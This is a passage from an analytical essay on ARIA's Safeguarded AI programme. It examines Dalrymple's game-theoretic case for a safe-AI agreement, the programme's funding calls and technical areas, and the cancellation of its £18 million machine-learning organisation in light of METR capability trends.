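If both players are on the safe route, neither wants to leave it, because leaving cuts a player's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both are racing with mainstream AI, neither wants to stop alone. A player that did would probably lose the race and still be exposed to its rival's accidents, so its payoff would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

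Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each alone, so each wants to hunt the stag only if the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

With the 2024 perceptions of 30 years and 3%, the game is worse than either. If both players chose safety, they would get about 0.23, less than the 0.28 they get by racing, so they would have no reason to want an agreement. Dalrymple calls this region "deadlock". A demonstration was meant to move the players from deadlock to the stag hunt.

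### Which assumptions the result depends on

Even in the stag hunt, a player should choose safety only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it thinks the rival will choose safety with probability q, the expected value of choosing safety is 0.656q + 0.080(1 − q), and that of choosing mainstream is 0.508q + 0.275(1 − q). The two are equal when q = 0.195/(0.195 + 0.148), or about 57%. A player with less confidence than that should choose mainstream, even if it accepts all of Dalrymple's numbers.

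This calculation uses 10 years and 17%, the figures Dalrymple expected to be true. But the players would act on their beliefs, and he expected them to believe 13 years and 6%. With those figures, the confidence a player needs rises from 57% to about 87%. The safe agreement would still be stable, but only barely, and very hard to reach.

The accident risk of mainstream AI, r, matters even more. A player who defects from a safe agreement gets a payoff of 0.95(1 − r) + 0.033, and one who stays gets 0.656. The two payoffs are equal when r is about 34%. Below that figure, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the safe agreement fails. Safety would be the best choice whatever the rival did only if r were above about 93%.

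The other inputs can be tested in the same way, by changing one at a time.

| Input | Dalrymple's value | Range in which the safe agreement is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk, mainstream | 50% | above about 34% |
| Accident risk, safe design | 0.6% | below about 24% |
| Discount rate | 5.33% a year | below about 9.5% |
| Length of the safe route | 10 years | under about 17 years |
| Value earned along the way | 16.9% | any |
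| Share kept by the loser to a safe winner | 99% | above about 49% |
| Share kept by the loser to a mainstream winner | 10% | any |
| Chance that safe design beats a mainstream rival | 5% | any |

The 5% of economic value, one of the four conditions in the theory of change, has little effect on whether the agreement is stable. If the safe systems earned nothing along the way, the agreement would still be stable for a route of up to about 13 years. With 5%, the limit is about 14 years, slightly short of the 15 in the thesis. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* had asked what share of valuable work could ever come with such proofs. That share matters to anyone who wants to sell the systems, but the game depends much more on how long the route takes.

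The strength of the guarantee also matters little. The agreement would hold even if safe design had a 20% accident risk, provided that everyone believed the mainstream risk was 50%. So the game gives a reason to want something much safer than mainstream AI, but no particular reason to want mathematical proof. The case for proof needs a separate argument, such as that rivals can check a proof.

Dalrymple chose the 50% by a rule for someone with no information, not from evidence about AI. The rule picks the probability whose greatest possible distance from the truth is smallest, which is 50% for any event that either happens or doesn't. It would also give 50% for safe design if he had not assumed that the guarantees supply the missing information. The rule may be a reasonable way to describe ignorance, but an agreement would depend on the players' own opinions about the risk in a real race.

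### How bad an accident has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar structure from a simpler model in which two sides choose whether to build superintelligent AI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of doom is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. The threshold is a risk of 1/(1 + k), where k is the harm of doom divided by the benefit of winning. This is 50% if the harm and benefit are equally large, and 10% if the harm is nine times larger.

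The same formula explains Dalrymple's 34%. A safe agreement is worth 0.66 to a player. Winning alone with mainstream AI is worth 0.34 more than that, and an accident is worth 0.66 less, so an accident is only about twice as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than that will find an agreement worth keeping at much lower levels of risk. The changeover in both models doesn't depend on how badly the loser fares when a mainstream rival wins, although people usually worry about this in a race.

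According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the risk at 10% or more. A player who put it at 10% and accepted Dalrymple's other numbers would get 0.89 by breaking a safe agreement and 0.66 by keeping it, and one such player is enough to ruin the agreement. But Dalrymple also drew a chart with a discount rate of 1%, for players who care about the distant future. There, the risk above which keeping the agreement is the better choice falls to about 9%, so a patient government that put the risk at 10% would narrowly prefer to keep it.

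A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that people might be impatient because building superintelligence quickly could let those who survive until then live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The same commenter added that if the two sides shared many values, most of the loser's values would probably still shape the future. That would not change the 34%, but it would lower the confidence a player needs in its rival, to about 41% if the loser kept half the value instead of a tenth.

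A demonstration could persuade people that the safe route would take less time and earn more than they had thought. It would not show that mainstream AI is dangerous or make anyone more patient. This is the weakest part of the theory of change, because the programme could not change two of the inputs that most influenced the result.

### Trust between rivals

Other critics doubt that any agreement could last. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable because a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. A cheated side therefore cannot retaliate, and the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating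 unless the risk of doom is well above 50%.

The post's answer is that a stag hunt doesn't need retaliation, because neither side wants to cheat once it is sure of the other. The hard part is becoming sure, and Dalrymple had a partial solution. He wanted the programme's tooling to be open source so that it could become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", with which rivals could check certificates from each other's AI systems against international norms. Ammann defended the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that guarantees anyone can audit help parties who don't trust each other to coordinate. She added that rivals could reuse world models and specifications, which would spread the cost of safety and make skipping it less tempting.

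But a certificate covers only the system it was written for. A country could present a genuine proof for one AI system while training another in an uninspected data centre. To reach even 57% confidence, its rival would need a way to look for the second system, and the gatekeeper doesn't provide one. *Who's Driving?* (2025) tries to fill this kind of gap. It uses its own game model to derive conditions for stable cooperation, and adds mechanisms such as cryptographic pre-registration. This approach relies on AI's software infrastructure being open to inspection in a way that nuclear and biological weapons are not.

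The practical steps in the 2024 thesis were modest by comparison. Dalrymple planned joint workshops, research visits and working groups, particularly with countries whose citizens don't need British security clearance to study sensitive technology, a group that excludes China. These contacts might have produced good mathematics but would have done little to build trust between the most likely rivals.

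Scientists from those rivals work together elsewhere. The committee that planned the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) included Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, and the document lists verification and societal resilience among its research areas. But its consensus is about what to study, and Dalrymple's argument depended on agreement about what could be built and how soon.

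Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that coordination is hopeless. She asks what makes it difficult when four of the people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the race is inevitable. Dalrymple's model suggests one possible answer, which is that people can sincerely believe the risk is 10% or 20% and still do better by racing.

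### The premises ARIA withdrew

ARIA gave up two parts of this argument in 2026. The first concerned access to dangerous AI. The applications work was based on the idea that customers would get the benefits of powerful AI through a gatekeeper, at much less risk than through the general-purpose chat interfaces that developers sell. This would protect the public only if the most dangerous models were unavailable without one. When it dropped the second phase of physical-world applications, ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that can be used for good or harm.

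Open release makes it much harder for a player to be confident that every rival will choose safety. Dalrymple's game has two players, but anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model. If there were five rivals deciding independently, and a single defector did as much damage as the one rival in the original game, a player would have to be about 89% sure of each rival to be 57% sure that all five would choose safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

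The second premise was that a demonstration would create timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow. In version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann wrote that such consensus had become "less likely" and that the programme would focus on societal resilience instead. She stated this in one sentence, without arguing for it. By then ARIA had also cancelled the £18 million award for the machine-learning work, so it gave up on consensus before anyone had built the demonstration, and the theory of change was never tested.

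ARIA no longer expected that the programme could move the world from "all mainstream", where it already was, to the other stable outcome in time. This does not refute the game theory, in which "all mainstream" was always one of the two stable outcomes.

### Resilience without an agreement

Societal resilience here means making the systems people depend on harder to break, whoever or whatever attacks them. It was already in the original plan, as the way to end the period of acute risk. Dalrymple had wanted rivals to hold back for about ten years while the defences were built, but Ammann's version does not require this.

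ARIA's cybersecurity call explains how the argument applies to software. Attackers have the advantage today because a defender must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one way in. ARIA thinks this advantage results from how people build software and is not inevitable. An attacker who only sends data to a machine has to find behaviour that the designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, there is no unintended behaviour to exploit. ARIA hopes that AI will make such proofs fast and cheap enough for wide use.

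This doesn't require rival AI developers to cooperate. A water company that installs a proven firewall is safer whether or not they do. Although the programme had once been meant to slow the race, Dalrymple also expected it to benefit the developers. In his interview with ARIA, he said that frontier AI companies want hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that the programme's open-source tools could supply them.

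The strategy still needs software companies, hospitals and grid operators to cooperate by adopting the verified components. Much of the benefit goes to people other than those who pay, which is a good reason for public funding. Proofs also protect against only some attacks. ARIA's argument leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers, and its call cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

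In the original game, resilience makes the race less deadly but also harder to stop. Suppose better defences cut the accident risk of mainstream AI from 50% to 30%. Two racing players would then get 0.385 each instead of 0.275. But the safe agreement breaks down when the risk is below 34%, so a player could now gain by defecting from it. This is a drawback only if an agreement was possible in the first place.

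People who reject much of Dalrymple's picture of the future also support resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, and argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who did expect powerful AI soon, thought most of the guaranteed-safety plan would come too late to matter but considered its software security work worth keeping. People can support a verified firewall whatever they believe about superintelligence, so resilience is far easier to defend as public spending than a plan to change the global race.

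The new aim is also smaller. The original plan required the defences to be ready before anyone released superhuman agents freely, while the new one requires them to keep up with whatever developers release. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme needed to make an impact sooner because AI would change society sooner than he had expected. Ammann kept a little of the earlier ambition. One of the three kinds of impact she hopes for is "discursive", in which working systems with quantitative guarantees gradually change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies think is achievable.

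## How the thesis became technical areas and calls for proposals

Before ARIA could fund this work, Dalrymple had to divide it into parts that separate teams could apply to work on. In the thesis, he split the general scepticism about guaranteed safety into three claims and set up a technical area to refute each one.

| Area | What sceptics claimed | What would refute them |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems |
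| Machine learning | Even with a specification, an AI system that provably meets it could not compete economically | A trained controller that, in simulation, has a verified limit on its risk and beats uncertified controllers on performance and resilience |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that runs one in its everyday operations |

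Dalrymple wrote that success in any one area would be valuable, but some areas depended more on the others. A good modelling language could help climate scientists or insurers even if the rest of the programme failed. The machine-learning team, however, needed a formal specification to train against, and the application teams needed a controller.

Dalrymple also relaxed the goal for applications before that work began. The original sceptics had doubted that companies would adopt the products. In the August 2024 call, he restated their claim as "guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI" and made everyday use by an operator a stretch goal. A team could refute the new claim with a strong pilot and a credible business case, even if no company ever adopted the product.

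### The four parts of tooling

In the theory part, mathematicians would define a common language for world models, specifications, controllers and proof certificates. Dalrymple wanted the result to be a single document about as long as a dissertation. No single project had to cover the whole language. He planned to pick a lead author from the first group of funded researchers to combine the group's work in the second year.

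Software developers working on infrastructure, which ARIA first called the "backend", would turn that document into code. A grid's engineers could keep their world model in a shared database that records every change, and the software would automatically check that the model's parts fit together. Dalrymple wanted it also to check proofs in several existing formats. When a proof failed, the software would produce a counterexample or a useful error message, which the machine-learning team could use in training.

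Designers working on human-AI interaction would build the screens that engineers would use to audit a model drafted by an AI assistant, and that operators would use to spot sensor readings the model had not predicted. The designers depended on almost everyone else, since they could not finish a screen until they knew what it had to display. Dalrymple planned to judge the designers by reviews from the other funded teams.

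For the fourth part, sociotechnical integration, Dalrymple sought economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to work out how people with conflicting interests could agree on a specification. He suggested tools such as the societal risk curve, common in nuclear power and aviation, which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A society might accept one death a year from some technology but not a disaster that kills thousands every year.

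The sociotechnical teams could pass on their results in several forms. A mathematical rule for combining people's preferences could become a training problem for the machine-learning team, an algorithm could go into the infrastructure, and the machine-learning organisation could write a decision-making procedure into its bylaws.

### What Dalrymple changed in 2024

In the theory call of April 2024, Dalrymple still listed sociotechnical work under machine learning, next to building world models, searching for proofs and training verifiable controllers. He later moved it into tooling because he expected to fund several academic groups that would publish openly, while the machine-learning work would be secret. The move also put some distance between the machine-learning organisation and the researchers who might examine how it governed itself.

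In the same revision, Dalrymple changed the machine learning area to a single award to one institution. He replaced its formal subdivisions with four objectives: building world models, reasoning coherently about them, verifying that a plan is safe, and training controllers. The reasoning objective was new. For example, an engineer might ask how likely a power line is to fail given a storm and a broken transformer. In a large world model, the exact answer could take too long to compute, so the AI system would have to estimate it without contradicting its other estimates.

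The four objectives depended on one another, and Dalrymple told applicants not to tackle them in isolation or in sequence. That was a good reason to fund one team, but doing so left the programme relying on a single supplier.

Dalrymple had also brought the applications call forward. He planned to open it in May 2024, but it opened on 7 August. The early start let pilot teams write test problems for the theorists, ranging from simple cases to ones of practical size. The teams had to draft their models by hand because the AI tools did not exist yet.

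ARIA originally numbered tooling (then called "scaffolding") TA1, machine learning TA2 and applications TA3. It has since cancelled the machine-learning area and renumbered applications as TA2, so "TA2" refers to machine learning in the 2024 and 2025 documents and to applications in those from 2026. ARIA has also moved the programme from the opportunity space "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

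### The calls and the money

Dalrymple issued six calls under the original design.

| Call | Date | Purpose | Money | Awards expected | Awards made | Applicants sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | Define the common language | £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 | 22 | Individuals, universities, companies, charities |
| Applications, first phase | 7 August 2024 | Pilot studies of customers' needs, data and test problems | £5.4m | About 10 | 9 | Product developers and their future customers |
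| Sociotechnical integration, first phase | 15 October 2024 | Ways to agree on risks and govern the systems | £3.4m | 2–6 | 6 | Economists, lawyers, social and political scientists |
| Infrastructure and human-AI interaction | 11 February 2025 | Build the software | £14.2m | 3–6 | No count on ARIA's funding page | Software developers strong in mathematics or design |
| Machine learning, first phase | 2 April 2025 | Write full proposals for the main award | £1m | Up to 5 | "A handful" | Founding teams, or organisations willing to create a non-profit |
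| Machine learning, second phase | 25 June 2025 | Carry out all the machine-learning research | £18m | 1 | None; ARIA cancelled it | UK-based non-profits, new or existing |

Dalrymple also planned second phases worth £1.9 million for theory, £1 million for sociotechnical work and £8.4 million for applications (£8.2 million elsewhere in the applications call). These bring the planned total to £56.8 million of the programme's £59 million. Tooling accounts for about £24 million, machine learning for £19 million and applications for nearly £14 million.

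That left only about £2 million unassigned, so ARIA could greatly expand one area only by taking money from another, as it did in 2026 when it moved the £18 million from machine learning to tooling. The cybersecurity call it issued on 20 May 2026 is part of the new design.

Theory is the only area where the number of awards far exceeded the plan. Dalrymple funded 22 projects, led by teams at universities as far away as Pisa and Tallinn, by small companies, and by two independent researchers. If the total stayed at £3.5 million, the average award was about £160,000, compared with at least £219,000 under the original plan. The larger group covered more kinds of mathematics, but someone then had to fit all of them into one language. Going from ten teams to 22 raises the number of pairs whose work might need reconciling from 45 to 231.

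### Choosing the teams

ARIA's staff first removed proposals that were out of scope and checked the rest for security risks and conflicts of interest. Dalrymple and expert reviewers, some from outside ARIA, then read what remained. They looked for projects that would contribute something unique to the programme, differed from work under way elsewhere, had a clear plan, dealt with ethical and legal risks, and came from strongly self-motivated people. They also considered the benefit to the UK. ARIA wanted proposals to "spike", which meant being outstanding in some respects even if weak in others.

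The reviewers informed the decision, but the final selection depended on how the projects fitted together, so a strong proposal could lose to a weaker one that filled a gap. Dalrymple could interview shortlisted applicants, and he had to justify his recommendations inside ARIA before they became final. Theory applicants could expect an answer about six weeks after the deadline.

Theory applicants had to say how their project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money, state the theorems they hoped to prove, and compare two or three possible approaches. In answers to applicants' questions, Dalrymple said an ideal response would offer three versions of an idea, explain why one is worse, and leave the choice between the other two open. He did not want anyone to propose a complete solution.

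He was willing to consider approaches that differed from his own, but was unlikely to fund one that clashed with probabilistic or causal modelling. Mathematicians therefore had a lot of freedom to choose a problem, but much less to choose the framework around it.

The theory teams could change the problem if it turned out to be wrong or too hard, but had to discuss any change with Dalrymple and probably the other theory teams. The software developers had a stricter arrangement, with agreed milestones and a decision after 12 months on whether to continue.

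Because theorists could change their goals, Dalrymple needed another way to judge their work. He planned a confidential survey that would ask funded teams twice a year whose results they were using and how well others collaborated. He described the measures as approximating each team's Shapley value, a team's share of the credit under a formula from game theory. This share is the average amount the team would add to a project if the teams joined one at a time, calculated over every possible order.

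Suppose a finished language is worth 6 and needs two parts. Only team A can supply the first part, but either team B or team C can supply the second. A's arrival completes the language in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 4. B and C each complete it in one order, so each gets 1, because a team earns little credit for work that another team in the programme could do.

A survey can only approximate this. A theorist working alone on a hard problem might get poor ratings for two years and then solve it. The theory teams were also rating colleagues they would soon compete with, since the planned second phase had little more than half the money of the first.

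### Who would own the results

Tooling had to be open, so funded teams would publish their writing under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, release their code under two permissive licences, and promise not to use patents aggressively. Dalrymple wanted ideas to spread quickly. He also hoped to build a global assurance mechanism on the tools, and private rights split among different owners would have made that harder.

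In the thesis, Dalrymple called for the opposite in machine learning: strict confidentiality agreements and protection against leaks of trained models and even of most concrete ideas for algorithms. He preferred trade secrets to patents, which make an invention public. He feared that the work would make AI easier to misuse, because a method for making an AI system meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. By June 2025, he no longer set rules on ownership and instead asked applicants to propose their own, but he still required a secure environment.

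Application teams could keep what they built as ordinary commercial property. In return, Dalrymple asked them to license their data to the tooling and machine-learning teams for non-commercial research. A company could also mark details of its needs as confidential to the programme. Without terms like these, a grid operator or a drug company would have had little reason to take part.

Each rule makes sense for its own area, but the areas had to exchange work constantly. Under the plan, the machine-learning organisation would eventually take over maintaining the open-source software, so an organisation built to keep secrets would have been responsible for code that rivals had to be able to trust.

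### The chain of deliveries

In the 2025 machine-learning calls, Dalrymple gave applicants a timetable for the other areas:

- May 2026: the machine-learning organisation signs off the initial requirements for the infrastructure and interaction software.
- July 2026: ARIA narrows the applications down to between two and four.
- September 2026: the theorists hand over the full definition of the language.
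- August or September 2027: the developers finish the software and pass its maintenance to the machine-learning organisation.
- End of 2027: the application teams deliver deployable products or pilots in real use.

The developers had about a year to implement the full definition, and the application teams had three or four months to use the finished software. If the theorists had been three months late and the developers had still needed a year, the software would have been ready only as the programme ended. Application teams could have reduced the effect of a delay by starting with prototypes, but they would then have had to rework their models whenever the language changed.

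Other dates fitted together badly. The developers were due to start in June 2025 and be reviewed after 12 months. At that review, in June 2026, ARIA would have had to decide whether to pay for the full implementation, three months before the language definition was complete. The theorists' second phase was due to end in September 2026, the month of the handover, so the plan included no money for them to answer the developers' questions after that. The application pilots had funding until the end of March 2026, but the choice of which to continue had moved from early 2026 to July.

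The machine-learning organisation was the most serious weak point. It was due to start work at the beginning of 2026, possibly as a new institution, and by May it had to know what it needed from everyone else's software. It then had to train the systems that the application teams would use, and later take over the code. No other team had any of these jobs in the timetable. Yet Dalrymple had warned in the same call that he might fund no team if none was good enough. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, so the programme never had such an organisation.

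Much of the work could continue without it. Mathematicians did not need a machine-learning team to define a language, and developers could build a proof checker that accepted proofs from any AI model. But some sociotechnical work lost its most obvious user. One of the six teams that Dalrymple funded, at the Centre for Future Generations, studied how organisations developing advanced AI should govern themselves, and the programme no longer had such an organisation to advise.

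The areas also depended on each other. Theorists wanted test problems from the application teams, who wanted tools based on the theory. The application teams needed the machine-learning team's AI systems to make a product, and that team's success would be measured on benchmarks the application teams built. Dalrymple dealt with this by having people begin with rough versions, such as models drafted by hand. In the revised thesis, he listed the shortest way to get each area started as something he was still trying to figure out.

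### What coordination bought and what it cost

The theory teams are the clearest example of why anyone would accept these difficulties. Specialists in Petri nets, probabilistic programming and dynamical systems often don't know each other's methods. With separate grants, each could publish excellent work that the others couldn't use. Dalrymple saw this fragmentation as part of the problem, and he required the teams to meet every quarter and look for ways to make their mathematics compatible.

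Central design also let ARIA pay for things that a specialist would be unlikely to propose alone, such as the shared database, the screens, and videos and tutorials explaining the more obscure mathematics to engineers. It gave researchers early contact with the people who might use their results.

The drawback of linking the projects was that one team's failure could ruin another team's work. Suppose five teams each have an independent 80% chance of delivering on time. If their projects are separate, four will succeed on average. If a final product needs all five, it has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of arriving on time. If each separate success is worth 1 and an incomplete product is worth nothing, linking the projects has a higher expected value only if the final product is worth more than about 12.

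Dalrymple had reason to think it would be worth far more than that, since he was looking for applications whose full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Some results would also remain if the chain was never completed, particularly the theorems and code from tooling, which would be public. But some teams took more risk than others. A mathematician could publish a good theorem whatever happened elsewhere, while an application team that never received its tools would have a detailed account of its customers' needs but no product to sell them.

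## The £18 million machine-learning organisation, its design and its cancellation

The application teams were waiting for tools that only one organisation would build. ARIA had set aside £18 million for that organisation, about 31% of the programme's budget, and wanted it working by the beginning of 2026. The winning team might have had to found it first.

### Four abilities to build

In the April 2025 call, Dalrymple gave the organisation four technical objectives. To meet them, its staff would train copies of an existing frontier model in different ways.

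The world-modelling objective was to turn what people know about a power grid or a drug trial into a mathematical model that experts could audit and that agreed with current science. The model also had to predict the effects of any action the controller might take, which is harder than fitting past data. For example, if grid engineers had discharged their batteries mainly on evenings when power was short, a model that learned only this correlation could wrongly predict that discharging batteries would cause shortages.

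The coherent-reasoning objective was to get consistent answers from a large world model. Suppose a power line fails in 30% of storms when a certain transformer is broken and in 10% when it is working, and the transformer is broken in 20% of storms. The line must fail in 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% of storms overall. A language model that estimates these probabilities separately might output 25% for the overall rate, since nothing in its construction makes its estimates agree. Exact calculation would guarantee consistency but is often too slow.

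Dalrymple suggested two shortcuts. The first is amortised inference, in which developers train a network in advance on many such questions so that it can approximate the answer to a new one almost at once. In the second, a network predicts where a conventional algorithm should search first, and the algorithm still does the reasoning.

To verify safety, an AI system would check a proposed action or plan against the specification, either by searching for a proof certificate or by using amortised inference to estimate the risk.

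The organisation's last objective was to train policies, the rules by which a controller chooses its next action. These had to do their job well and carry a safety guarantee for a stated period. The organisation also had to train backup policies that were less efficient but safe in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple wanted the results to beat uncertified alternatives, such as a language model running in a loop. He was mainly interested in preventing harm that the AI system itself might cause.

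Applicants had to propose a way to measure progress on each objective and use it to score existing off-the-shelf tools. They then had to forecast how those scores would rise over two years from both their own work and general progress in AI, which they were to assume would not slow down. ARIA was therefore asking applicants to estimate how much of the work would happen without them, months before it cancelled the award.

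### Why ARIA wanted a new non-profit

Because he feared misuse of the methods, Dalrymple cared as much about who would own the technology as about who could build it.

In an earlier call for expressions of interest, ARIA had asked for a UK organisation with a diverse board whose "key mission" was to make sure decisions about developing and releasing the technology were right. By 2025 this had become the board's "sole mission", and the decisions had to serve humanity and society. The organisation would decide case by case whether to release a paper, a commercial licence or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), even to the programme's own application teams. It also needed security good enough to stop leaks, since nobody can take back a stolen model.

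For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly because Dalrymple did not expect them to meet the standards for governance and security. A company's owners may want to sell a powerful method as widely as possible, while a university exists to publish and has many people passing through its laboratories. Either could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The affiliate could share the parent's brand, take its money and license its technology. Dalrymple gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what a university might help to create.

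Many of his questions to applicants were about what might go wrong later. He asked how they would make non-profit status as permanent as the law allows, and how they would stop the technology from passing to a spin-off, a successor body or an exclusive licensee. He also asked how they would get enough computing power without compromising the board's independence.

Applicants had to show conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, or 20% of ARIA's award. This money would pay for non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA also wanted the organisation to survive without ARIA's support after 2027.

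Even with the outside money, the budget was small for these ambitions. If each employee cost £250,000 a year including overheads, £21.6 million would pay for about 43 people for two years and leave nothing for computing. The organisation could never have trained its own frontier model, so its value depended on adding something to other developers' models that those developers would not soon add themselves.

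Dalrymple allowed up to 50 pages for the full application, with up to ten for the technical plan and up to 40 for the organisation. Excellent machine-learning researchers could easily have had no good answer about charity law, and a group with a well-designed charter might have had no one who could train a controller.

### The teams in Phase 1

Dalrymple split the competition in two partly to reduce this risk. In Phase 1, ARIA would pay up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. Teams could meet at least twice with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. Applicants did not need a Phase 1 grant to enter Phase 2.

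ARIA also kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plan with the other teams, so that the winner could use the best structure, whichever team had thought of it.

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), its spending register for July to September 2025, lists two Safeguarded AI awards whose length and timing match Phase 1. The Manufacturing Technology Centre, which helps industrial firms adopt new methods, received £99,975 for three months, and a small company called Recursive Safeguarding received £106,750 for the same period. ARIA dated the awards 10 and 18 July, less than 12 weeks before the Phase 2 deadline, so the teams had less time than the original plan allowed unless they started before signing.

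In September, ARIA also paid £25,594 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a research project that the register does not link to any programme. Conjecture was a natural candidate, and companies could enter Phase 1 because the ban applied only to the eventual host. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) had proposed building AI systems whose limits people can predict, which the company considered much simpler than directly aligning an artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple had a similar aim but wanted to achieve it by checking a system's outputs against a specification.

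### How ARIA stopped the competition

Phase 2 applications were due by 1 October 2025. ARIA planned to finish its review on 27 October, tell applicants on 17 November whether it had provisionally selected them, and confirm its final choice in December.

In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple described how the process ended. He had told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select no team. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said that stopping so close to the deadline had not occurred to him, but he quickly agreed once he saw that it was possible. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who said, "Great, let's do it."

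Dalrymple's remark about the deadline places the conversation around the beginning of October, about two months before ARIA explained the decision in public. He did not give the date, say when ARIA told the applicants or describe how they reacted. The timing mattered to them because a team that heard in mid-September could have stopped writing, while by November it would already have finished its application, found donors willing to promise £3.6 million and perhaps collected letters from people who had agreed to join.

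In April, Dalrymple had warned that he might fund no team if none gave him enough confidence. By the autumn he had a different reason for funding none. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities it was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default" in general-purpose models. An applicant could therefore have met every published criterion and still been rejected.

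### The trend behind the decision

Next to the interview, ARIA printed a graph of data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon, and introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

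When METR published the paper in March 2025, the leading model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later models were well ahead of that trend.

| Model | Release | METR's first estimate | Projection from 50 minutes, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | (starting point) |
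| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | more than 10 hours | about 2 hours 35 minutes |

The estimates at the bottom of the table are very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. But the gap is large, and it kept growing after ARIA made its decision.

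Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that the last four or five together had changed his mind. He gave no figures for his expectations, so it is hard to tell how large his error was. METR's paper, published two weeks before ARIA opened Phase 1, had also reported that progress since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling about every four months. Projecting that rate from the same starting point would have given about two hours for GPT-5 and nearly four for Claude Opus 4.5.

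The faster general models improve, the sooner a specialised model loses its lead. Suppose the organisation's training had let a model handle tasks four times as long as those its general starting model could handle. General models would catch up after two doublings in task length, which would take 14 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster one. The award was to last two years, and a new organisation would have spent part of that time hiring.

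That is a good argument for abilities that improve along with software engineering. METR's measure is much weaker evidence about the rest of the plan. A computer can score most of METR's tasks automatically, but nobody can score a new model of a power grid that way. A 50% success rate is also far from a guarantee, which matters a lot unless something, such as a proof checker, can catch the failures.

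### Which abilities arrived by default

Dalrymple predicted that "many" of the abilities would arrive "soon". A year later, general models had done best at searching for proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. The proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm could solve a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that this proof was also machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler ones within days.

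The gatekeeper also divides the work between a proof-finder and a checker. An organisation with £18 million and nine months of work behind it would have had almost no chance of building a better proof-finder than the leading AI companies. Dalrymple's forecast on this objective soon proved right.

Proving a theorem is only part of what he meant by safety verification. Mathematicians had stated the Unique Games Conjecture precisely long before anyone could prove it, but engineers who want to certify a controller may have to work out which statement is both useful and true, and retrain the controller if no such statement exists. ARIA also regarded the verification of ordinary software as unfinished. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, its staff asked how far beyond the current frontier AI could take proofs about software, and late in 2026 ARIA was paying eight teams to find out whether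 AI could help produce such proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

General models can do only part of the world-modelling work. They can draft a mathematical model quickly, and the toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt shows how much technical work they can do alone. But that toolkit already existed, so Claude had something to copy. A team that models a grid or a supply chain for the first time has no finished version to compare with, and much of what it needs to know isn't written down. HASH, the software company that led one of the application pilots, had interviewed more than 80 people who worked in pharmaceutical supply chains.

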